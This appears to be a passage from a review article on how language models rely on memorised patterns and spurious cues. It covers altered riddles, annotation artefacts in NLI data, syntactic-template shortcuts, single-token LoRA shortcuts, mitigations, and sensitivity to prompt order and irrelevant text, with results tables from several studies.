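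The contestant's first door was equally likely to hide any of the three prizes. What matters is how likely the host was to reveal the ordinary sheep in each case:

- If the first door hides the special sheep, he had to reveal the ordinary one (probability 1).
- If it hides the ordinary sheep, he could not have revealed it (probability 0).
- If it hides the car, he chose between two sheep (probability 1/2).

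The probability that the contestant already has the special sheep is therefore 1/(1 + 0 + 1/2) = 2/3. He should keep his door, but several models gave switching as the answer.

Avena and colleagues also report average scores of 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive problems. The best configuration, GPT-5.4 with reasoning, scored 0.84 on the counterintuitive problems. This gap is weaker evidence of recall than the masked paradox results, because the two sets contain different problems and the counterintuitive ones may be harder. With only 20 counterintuitive problems, a few difficult ones can also change the average a lot.

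### Muddy children and gymnasts

*Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) varies the story and the logic of puzzles separately. The puzzles are about what people can work out from what others know. In the best-known example, ten children have been playing in the mud, and each can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether each child knows if theirs is. Suppose two are muddy. Each of those two sees one muddy forehead and cannot answer in the first round. When the other muddy child cannot answer either, each realises that their own forehead must also be muddy. In general, if k children are muddy and the father has said "at least q", the muddy ones first know in round k − q + 1.

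The researchers told this puzzle as three classic stories and four new ones, such as gymnasts who want to know whether they have reached a final. They also wrote versions in which each person sees only a random selection of the others. The formula fails in these versions, so the solver has to list the possible combinations and rule them out round by round. The father announced "at least eight" of ten, which leaves 56 initial combinations.

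| Model | Classic story, everyone visible | New story, everyone visible | Classic story, partial view | New story, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

These are F1 scores averaged over the "yes" and "no" cases, where 1 is perfect. When the puzzle kept its usual logic, changing the story made almost no difference, whereas disguising the problems in the probability study made the models do worse. One likely reason is that Gabay and colleagues kept the sentences in the same order and swapped only the people and objects, so the models could still recognise the puzzle.

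The steep fall with partial views is weaker evidence of reliance on familiar patterns, because those versions also take much more work to solve. Once the usual formula no longer applied, GPT-5 did better when the puzzle was about gymnasts than when it was about muddy children, which suggests that the classic story led the model to use the wrong method. GPT-5-nano showed the opposite pattern, so this effect is not general.

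The table omits five models that scored near chance on the ordinary muddy-children puzzle, including Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 46%. The prompt required the answer before the explanation, so a model could work the puzzle out only if it reasoned before writing its response.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Much of this work responds to *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024), which argued that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not truly reason. *GSM-Symbolic* turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and used each to produce 50 variants with new names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the originals than they typically did on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

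Models can get a problem wrong when it includes a remark that should not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of every model tested, and that of Phi-3-mini by more than 65%.

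ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* soon criticised the study's statistics, using it as an example of conclusions drawn without enough testing. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, then reran 20 of the open models. A model that fails on one variant of a question is more likely to fail on the others, so fifty variants are not fifty independent tests. After allowing for this, they found a significant change in only 8 of the 20 models. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not grow significantly. Correcting for the larger numbers made the change insignificant in four of the eight.

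Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only two models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. A change that fails a significance test may still be real, particularly with only 100 original questions. All 20 models were small and old, so neither study provides much evidence about current ones.

The kiwi problem has a different weakness. School problems seldom mention a number for no reason, so a reader may suspect that the small kiwis are supposed to matter. Apple, where most of the original team worked, did not release these questions, so a replication in March 2026 used 945 new ones, with distractions written by Claude Opus 4.6. Scores again dropped sharply for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the distractions to be irrelevant. One that it rejected said that officials had later counted three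 of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could well change his total. On the 117 questions that passed, the three models lost at most 2 points, which could be due to chance.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer training cannot explain its recovery on the clean questions. Most of its original drop probably came from ambiguous questions. However, the filter that selected the clean questions was a language model, and a second model judged three times as many distractions to be irrelevant. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either filter.

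### Recall, a charitable guess or a bad question?

Flawed questions explain much less of the trouble models have with altered riddles and puzzles. People answered four in five of the altered riddles correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro nine in ten, so most of the riddles must have an answer that can be found. One of the exceptions asks whether the reader can spell "that" without any T's. The answer key treats "no" as the literal reply, but its explanation uses the same wordplay as the original riddle. Several of the original riddles also have a sensible answer without a trick. For example, the cowboy could have arrived just after midnight on Sunday and left that morning. The figures above count such answers as correct. When Fascendini and colleagues accepted only the expected answer, the models' scores still dropped.

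The variants in *PHANTOM RECALL* are more open to doubt. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet, and the intended answer is apparently that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded questions when a model found an unintended but valid answer, and they gave 43 open-ended questions a restricted set of answers. Some of o3's 40% error rate may still come from questions like the one about the dog.

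A more serious alternative is that the model recognises the riddle, notices the change and treats it as the user's misquotation. People commonly do this, and it is often helpful. This would also explain the memorisation check, because a model can only identify a misquotation of a riddle it has memorised. The disguised unpuzzles do not rule it out either, because a question about Chelsea fans would not look like a misquotation of one about chameleons.

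Two of the examples are hard to explain as a model taking the change for a typing error. In the reversed Monty Hall problem, several sentences explain why the contestant wants a sheep, so a model is very unlikely to treat that as a mistake. In the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 used the new number correctly in its calculation, so it had not treated the number as a typing error. It still followed the method of the original proof, found that the obstacle had disappeared and concluded that the answer was yes. It missed the simpler solution, in which the purple and yellow chameleons pair off. Because its answer was right, a test that checked only answers would not have detected this fault.

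In another test, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five small open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, but the best model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reached only 56.4%. If most errors had come from charitable guesses about what the question meant, telling the models this should have helped more. But these small models may have ignored the instructions or found the puzzles too hard.

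Recall is therefore the best explanation for many of these errors, but nobody has shown what share of the riddle errors it explains. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related defence, that it is statistically rational to expect a trick in anything that looks like a riddle. They reply that the model has still failed to check whether this question contains one, which is the failure that matters to a user who meant exactly what he wrote. When a question looks like a misquoted riddle, a model could point this out and answer both versions, but the riddle experiment allowed only one answer, so it could not show whether any of the nine models would have done this.

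## What shortcuts do models learn from task and instruction data?

Developers have little control over which riddles appear in a model's pre-training text, but they choose the data for fine-tuning and instruction tuning. These smaller datasets also contain spurious correlations, often because the people who wrote them repeated the same patterns.

### The annotators' habits

Researchers studied this problem early on in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not reveal the answer. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses. It labeled 67% of the test items in the SNLI dataset correctly,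 while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

This happens because annotators found quick ways to write the examples. These online workers received a premise and had to write one hypothesis for each label. To write a sentence that must be true, they often made the premise vaguer, for example by changing "dog" to "animal". For a neutral sentence they added a reason or purpose, and for a contradiction they used words such as "no", "nobody" and "never". "Cat" also became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises described photographs of dogs. Researchers call such cues annotation artefacts.

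SNLI's instructions may have encouraged these habits. They paired the sample premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly linked to entailment in the finished dataset. Hypothesis length is also a cue. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

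Replacing the annotators with language models does not solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could also label model-written hypotheses without the premise. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests the models produce similar cues.

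Some cues arise by chance. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) proves, for an idealised dataset, that a few uninformative words will lean towards one label. If there are V such words, the expected number that lean far enough to matter is at least

V(1 − Φ(γ/σ)),

where γ is the smallest lean that matters, σ is the typical size of a chance lean, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 words and a γ three times as large as σ, this gives about 13 words. More data makes σ smaller and so removes these chance cues, though not the ones that annotators introduce.

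### Word overlap

A cue can also lie in the relation between two sentences. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model could get this right by assuming that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The same rule wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) found 2,158 examples in MNLI's training data that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right in 89% of these cases.

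Training for average accuracy favors this rule, because only the 261 exceptions train the model towards a better one. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those by learning a second shortcut, which labels every such pair a contradiction. That leaves 128 examples, about 5% of the total, from which the model can learn that word order matters.

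To test whether models follow the rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which word overlap gives the right answer for half. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a leading model of the time. All four did well on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs where overlap misleads, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other tests had indicated that BERT can tell a subject from an object, so the training data probably caused much of the failure.

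### Do these cues still affect newer models?

Recent models do better on HANS, but some still do worse when word overlap is misleading. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that a prompted Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified 98.9% of the pairs where overlap points to the right answer, but only 42.3% of those where it points to the wrong one.

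*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on sentences with all the nouns deleted. People find many such sentences difficult or impossible to label. The seven models that answered without reasoning kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose annotators had to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items per task.

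MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have memorised it. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected new premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, which removed words such as "not", all seven models tested this way kept more of their accuracy on the other items. Memorisation cannot explain these results, because no model had seen the items.

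The experiment shows that the models can use these cues, but not that they depend on them in normal use. Given complete sentences, every model got at least 93% of the cue-free items right. A model may rely on "not" only when the more useful words are missing. The two sets of items also differed in other ways (the cue-free hypotheses were longer), and usually only one volunteer checked each item.

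Even a strong cue in the data may have no effect on a particular model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) removed cues from MNLI examples while trying to preserve the correct label, and measured whether the models' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested, but RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pre-training, relied on six. Neither relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although this combination multiplies the odds of a contradiction by ten.

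### Sentence patterns in instruction data

Grammar can be a less visible cue in instruction data. Developers often build this data by inserting many examples into a fixed set of prompts, so questions on one subject share the same grammar. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether models learn to link that grammar to the subject.

They describe grammar by syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in the training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. The test uses five versions of each prompt:

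| Version | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | Where is Paris located? |
| Synonym | The words, but not the meaning or the template | Whereabouts is Paris situated? |
| Antonym | The words and the meaning, but not the template | Where is Paris undefined? |
| Disfluent | Random words fill the same template | Quickly sit Paris clouded? |
| Paraphrase | The template, but not the meaning | Can you tell me where to find Paris? |

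A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may be following the template, or it may have memorised that Paris goes with France. To tell these apart, Shaib and colleagues also vary the domain, meaning the subject area. Within a domain, the template is one that the model learned with that kind of question. Across domains, it comes from another kind. A model that has memorised the pair will say "France" in both cases, while a model that follows syntax will do so only within the domain. Each kind of behaviour should have its own profile:

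| What the model has learned | Accuracy within the domain | Accuracy across domains |
|---|---|---|
| The task | High on exact, synonym and paraphrase, low on the rest | The same |
| The pair of names | High on all five | High on all five |
| The exact prompt | High on exact only | Not needed for the diagnosis |
| A word shortcut | High on exact and synonym, low on antonym and disfluent | Low |
| A syntax shortcut | High on exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Low |

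For a controlled experiment, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own template and a deliberately vague wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The models then had to supply the second name in each pair. The table gives accuracy within the domain, then across domains, for the instruction-tuned models:

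| Model size (parameters) | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

On the exact, synonym and antonym versions, accuracy fell by 0.37 to 0.54 when the template came from another domain. The drop was no smaller in larger models. Scores on disfluent prompts were low, which does not fit the pattern expected from a syntax shortcut and suggests that the template alone was not enough to produce the answer.

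The prompts' vague wording makes the errors hard to interpret, because often only the template could indicate which fact the researchers wanted. One prompt mentioned "a fundamental association linking Catalonia with its corresponding", in a template used in training to say what kind of thing something is. The model answered "province", but the researchers wanted "Spain". This is good evidence that the model had learned what the template signals, but weaker evidence that syntax overrides meaning, because the sentence meant so little. Some of the antonym prompts have a similar flaw. For example, to "lack a superficial detachment" is a double negative, so it arguably still describes a connection.

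Shaib and colleagues then tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a widely used instruction dataset. On Sentiment140, which asks whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on synonym prompts within the domain and 0.48 across domains. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and GPT-4o-mini from 1.00 to 0.44. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both. On a language inference task, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.84 within the domain and 0.81 across domains, which the researchers took as a sign of memorisation.

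These falls in accuracy probably overstate the effect of syntax. The researchers did not know which templates each model had seen with which examples, so they inferred it from the answers. They counted a template as within the domain if the model answered correctly with the exact wording, and as across domains if it answered wrongly. A prompt that has failed once will often fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, so accuracy would have fallen somewhat even if syntax played no part. Within the domain, OLMo-2-7B also scored only 0.46 on antonym prompts and 0.15 on disfluent prompts, which by the researchers' profiles looks more like a word shortcut than a syntax shortcut.

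Only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on these tasks, so Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They did not test any reasoning models. They also found that the link between syntax and subject can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

Preference data, which records which of two answers someone judged better, also contains cues. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a benchmark of such judgements, and found that a teacherly opening was associated with the preferred answer to mathematics questions. On factual questions, Markdown headings helped predict which answer was preferred. They did not test a model on this data, so they showed only that the cues exist.

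### A single token

Fine-tuning can teach a model a shortcut based on a single token, a word or part of a word that the model processes as one unit. Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, showed this with LoRA, a popular, low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. They inserted a date at a random place in every training text of one class. When they put a date into all 25,000 test texts, the model assigned 24,686 to that class and 314 to the other. A model fine-tuned without the inserted dates split the texts 14,003 to 10,997.

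Models learned the shortcut even when only a quarter to a half of the samples contained the token. Country names and HTML tags worked as well as dates, and the token's position in the text made little difference. Such cues can get into data by accident, through leftover markup, prompt templates or metadata. Suppose a company exports its refund complaints from one system and its delivery complaints from another, and only the first system leaves an HTML tag in the text. The tag then predicts the category perfectly, so training does little to teach the model what a refund is.

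Ordinary cleaning may not remove the cue. In his thesis, *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) paraphrased the training texts with language models and ran them through grammar correctors. Neither method reliably removed the inserted tokens, and the tokens that remained were enough to steer the fine-tuned model.

Adding more trainable parameters increased reliance on a single inserted token, but generally reduced reliance when the inserted tokens equaled 10% of the text's length. In the 10% test on film reviews, with the fewest trainable parameters, a helpful cue raised accuracy by 20 points for a model with 22 million parameters and by less than 1 point for Llama-3-8B. The smaller gain does not show that Llama-3-8B ignored the cue, because it already classified nearly every review correctly and had little room to improve.

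### What can developers change in training?

The most direct remedy is to vary the phrasing, so that no wording or template goes with only one label or subject. Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied syntax within each domain, but they did not test this by training a model. *HypoNLI* (2020) notes that asking annotators for more diverse wording makes their work slower and more expensive. Deleting the easy examples afterwards is cheaper, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that it can create new cues. For example, if a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then predicts the other two labels.

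Counterfactual examples keep the cue but change the label, or remove the cue and keep the label. When McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, models relied less on word overlap. But someone has to identify the cue first and then write examples for it. Language models can now do much of the writing, but their edits need checking. Ravuru and Srivastava used one model to edit examples and another to check the edits. When they audited 100 of the accepted edits, 94 still had the correct label.

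Group-robust training no longer aims for the lowest average error. A method called Group DRO instead minimises the error of whichever group currently does worst:

minimise max_g (average error in group g).

In the overlap case, the 261 exceptions would form their own group, so the model could no longer offset failures on them by doing well on the other 2,158. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compares BERT trained with this method, with ordinary training, and with the paper's own method, InterpoLL. Each cell gives accuracy on the ordinary test set, then accuracy on examples where the shortcut tends to fail.

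| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference (MNLI) | 84.9% / 62.4% | 84.3% / 72.5% | 84.6% / 75.6% |
| Abusive tweets (FDCL18) | 81.3% / 35.6% | 76.2% / 57.3% | 78.8% / 61.2% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 85.2% / 63.5% | 82.1% / 69.5% | 84.7% / 73.9% |

Group DRO lowers ordinary accuracy by up to 5 points here, and it requires a group label for each training example. InterpoLL estimates the groups with a small, weak model, on the assumption that such a model will follow the shortcut and get the exceptions wrong. It then mixes the internal representation of each typical example with that of an exception with the same label, which weakens the cue. A weak model also gets some examples wrong because they are mislabelled or difficult, so the groups are approximate.

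The best method depends on the task. Ravuru and Srivastava found that retraining only the last layer of BERT on balanced groups raised its worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. This did not help on language inference, where a version of product-of-experts training worked best. In this training, a second model learns only the cues, so the main model gains less from learning them too. It raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, and lowered its accuracy on MNLI by at most 1.2 points.

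An ordinary test set can fail to show such a gain. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the method made only a 0.20-point difference on SNLI, but SNLI's test items contain the same artefacts as its training data. Suppressing a cue can also cause new errors. In one of Ravuru and Srivastava's comparisons, the approach that more strongly weakened the link between minority groups and toxicity produced fewer false alarms on comments that mention those groups, but it missed more of the abuse aimed at them.

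It takes less work to tell the model about the cue during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance went with higher ratings, using prompts that told the model to rely on this link. When tested without that instruction on reviews with the link reversed, the model did much better than one trained with ordinary prompts. This may be because the instruction already accounts for the link, so training pushes the model less toward learning it as a general rule. The developer still has to know the cue to name it in the prompt.

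Gui and Ji's causality-aware post-training works without anyone knowing which associations are misleading. It removes the events from a reasoning problem, leaving only the logical structure. GPT-4o-mini, guided by two or three examples from a human, replaces each event (such as "husbands set the alarm") with a symbol, and a program then assigns random capital letters to the symbols. Because the letters change between problems, the model being trained cannot learn to link any of them with an answer. Trained this way on only 100 examples, models of about 3 billion parameters outperformed conventionally fine-tuned models and larger models on two tests of formal reasoning, including versions with unfamiliar events.

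Even after training, every new question must go through the same replacement step, and a mistake in that step changes the problem. The method also suits only tasks in which the events are irrelevant to the answer. In a restaurant review, for example, replacing "the soup was cold" with "A was B" removes the information needed to judge the review.

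## How do order, wording and irrelevant text in a prompt change the answer?

A prompt can bias a model without further training. The order of the examples, the name of a category or a block of meaningless text can change the model's answer, even though the right answer stays the same.

### The order and names of the labels

In 2021, the order of the examples in a prompt could decide whether in-context learning worked at all. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label others. Reordering the four examples could raise its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

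They traced this instability to three biases. Majority label bias is a preference for the answer that appears most often among the examples. Recency bias is a preference for answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority label bias. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Common token bias is a preference for words that were frequent in the pre-training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The name a developer gives a category can therefore affect how often the model uses it.

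Order has a smaller effect in newer models. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, most of them small and open, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Reordering a set changed accuracy nearly as much as replacing the examples did (standard deviations of about 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points). A standard deviation of 2 points means the best and worst of ten orders typically differ by about 6 points. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order than the average model, but the study did not include the full GPT-5.

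The researchers also tried choosing an order in advance by comparing several on labelled examples. For classification, comparing 16 to 32 orders was enough to find one with over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled examples were enough for the comparison. The choice did not carry over to other tasks. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set.

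Recency bias also persists. *SMMILE* (2025) reported it in tests of medical models that read both images and text. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies 24 components inside Qwen3-4B that counteract it. Disabling these components made the model prefer whichever label came last.

### Dividing out the bias

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. It measures which label the model prefers when there is nothing to judge. The developer keeps the instructions and examples but replaces the review with an empty input, such as "N/A", and records the probability p₀(y) that the model gives each label y. For a real review with probabilities p(y), the corrected values are

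q(y) = [p(y) / p₀(y)] / Σ [p(y′) / p₀(y′)],

where the sum covers all the labels and makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 for the empty input, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for the empty input gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.333, which rescale to about 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from positive to negative. With two labels, this is the same as moving the threshold, here from 0.5 to 0.7 for "positive".

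With no examples in the prompt, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news stories from 43.9% to 73.9%. It made almost no difference where the model was already accurate. For example, with eight labelled film reviews in the prompt, accuracy went from 95.6% to 95.3%. In one test on news stories, calibration raised accuracy from 48.5% to between 57.3% and 66.5%, depending on which empty input stood in for the missing story.

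Calibration treats any preference the model shows on an empty input as an error. If 70% of a shop's reviews really are positive, then a 0.7 probability of "positive" is a sensible guess when there is no review, and dividing it out discards useful information. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) cites earlier work in which estimates from empty inputs made results worse. Calibration also needs the model's probabilities, so it can't be used with a service that returns only text.

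### The order of the options

Option-position bias is a preference for a particular letter or place in a list of choices. It also affects models used as judges to compare two pieces of work. *PageRecall* (2026) describes this bias in a system that answers questions about scientific papers. On 50 four-option questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the right answers were probably spread about evenly.

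Shuffling the options can correct a preference for one letter, such as D, without access to probabilities. The developer asks the same question several times with the options in different orders, matches the answers by their content rather than their letter, and takes a majority vote. If probabilities are available, the developer can average them instead. When each option appears equally often in each position, a preference for D helps every option equally. In the PageRecall system, voting changed four answers, all from wrong to right, and raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. Four answers are too few to predict the gain elsewhere.

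A single score for this bias can hide what a remedy has changed. Ok and colleagues rotated the options so that each appeared once at every letter. A question that always gets the same answer then adds equally to every letter's total, so only changing answers can make the totals uneven. This leads to an exact identity:

unevenness of the letters chosen = flip rate × positional skew.

The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes with the order of the options. The positional skew is how unevenly those changing answers fall across the letters. Both the skew and the overall score are measured as standard deviations. A model with a flip rate of 40% and a skew of 0.05 and a model with a flip rate of 10% and a skew of 0.20 have the same overall score of 0.02, but the first is unreliable on four times as many questions.

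Across 41 open models, dividing each option's probability by the model's estimated preference for its letter mainly reduced the skew toward certain letters. Almost all the answers that had changed with the order of the options still changed. Combining the answers from each order and its reverse removed about a third of these changes, but the answers to some of those questions were then consistently wrong.

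Changes in order or wording barely affect strong reasoning models on questions they almost always answer correctly. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the answer options in their original order and 98.7% after shuffling, and the scores of Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed just as little. GPT-5's score varied by only 0.2 points across three prompts, which ranged from a bare question to detailed instructions with an expert persona. Earlier models could be far more sensitive. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which changes as small as removing the colon after "Passage" made performance highly unstable.

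The law-school test could not have revealed much sensitivity to order in these models, though, because they answered almost every question correctly. A question whose answer changes must be wrong in at least one order. Ok and colleagues use this to show that the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − A), where K is the number of options and A is the average accuracy. For five options and 98.8% accuracy, the limit is 6%. The two small models in Ku's test, which scored about 57% and 63%, switched between right and wrong on 25% to 30% of the questions after shuffling. Much of that may be randomness, because both often gave different answers to the same question even when the order stayed the same.

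The number of options matters too. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B changed at most 2.4% of its answers on simple sorting tasks with three or five options. With 20 options, a full shuffle changed 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's answers and 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's, according to *Consider, Then Choose* (2026). Rearranging only the options that the models had practically ruled out still changed 6.0% and 15.3% of their answers, respectively. A preference for certain letters cannot explain these changes, because the likely answers kept their letters.

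Accuracy can also drop after shuffling because a model has memorised the published questions. *ABCD* (2026) found that many models scored highest on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, when the options were in their original order. The paper attributes this to positional bias, but memorisation may also be a cause. Shuffling also cannot help when the wording of the right option gives it away. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) makes this point about legal exams, where models could pick some answers without seeing the question.

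### Counting a long list

Order has a much larger effect when a model must weigh every item in a long list. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 recent models sets of 2,000 short texts and asked which of two labels was more common in each set. One label applied to 1,100 texts and the other to 900. The researchers arranged the same texts in seven orders.

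Every model was at least 40 points more accurate in its best order than in its worst, and the gap was about 90 points for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. Models generally did best when the texts with the majority label came first. These gaps are imprecise, because most orders had only ten test questions for each of three samples of texts, and some models often ran out of space before answering. But Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always gave an answer and still had a 40-point gap.

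The models' written reasoning suggests that they judge the whole list by its beginning. Chen and colleagues read the reasoning behind 222 wrong answers. In 72% of cases, the model mainly discussed texts from the beginning of the list and usually stopped within the first 200. This shortcut would work quite well on a well-shuffled list, because the first 200 texts would have the same majority as the whole list about nine times in ten. It fails when the list is sorted, for instance by date or by shop.

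Prompts that told the model to consider every text did not reliably help. The researchers had kept only texts that two of the models could label correctly one at a time, so the difficulty lay mostly in combining them. It would probably be safer to have the model label each text separately and count the labels with an ordinary program. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports that newer models have largely overcome their trouble finding facts in the middle of long texts. The two results are compatible because finding one fact does not require weighing all the others.

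### Meaningless text

Prompts often contain text that has nothing to do with the question, such as old messages or poor search results. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested an extreme case by placing a 10,000-token block of invented words before each question. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge; Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard expert questions; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. Eight models answered each question 20 times without the extra text and twice with each of ten different blocks. Six of the models ran without reasoning, and the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran on their lowest reasoning setting because they cannot turn reasoning off.

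For each question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the meaningless text minus its accuracy without it. Instability is the average size of this change over N questions, regardless of direction:

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|.

Worst-tail degradation is the average fall in accuracy among the tenth of questions where accuracy fell most. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 40% on one of ten questions, rises from 30% to 80% on another, and stays the same on the rest. Average accuracy has not changed, but instability is 10 points and worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

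The results followed this pattern. All figures in the table are percentage points, and the last four columns give worst-tail degradation.

| Model | Largest change in average accuracy | Highest instability | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 12.2 | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.2 | 26.2 | 21.7 | 18.8 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 19.7 | 22.7 | 5.4 | 11.8 |
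| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 15.9 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 | 6.6 | 21.4 | 22.7 | 15.6 | 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 11.3 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 12.2 | 51.6 |
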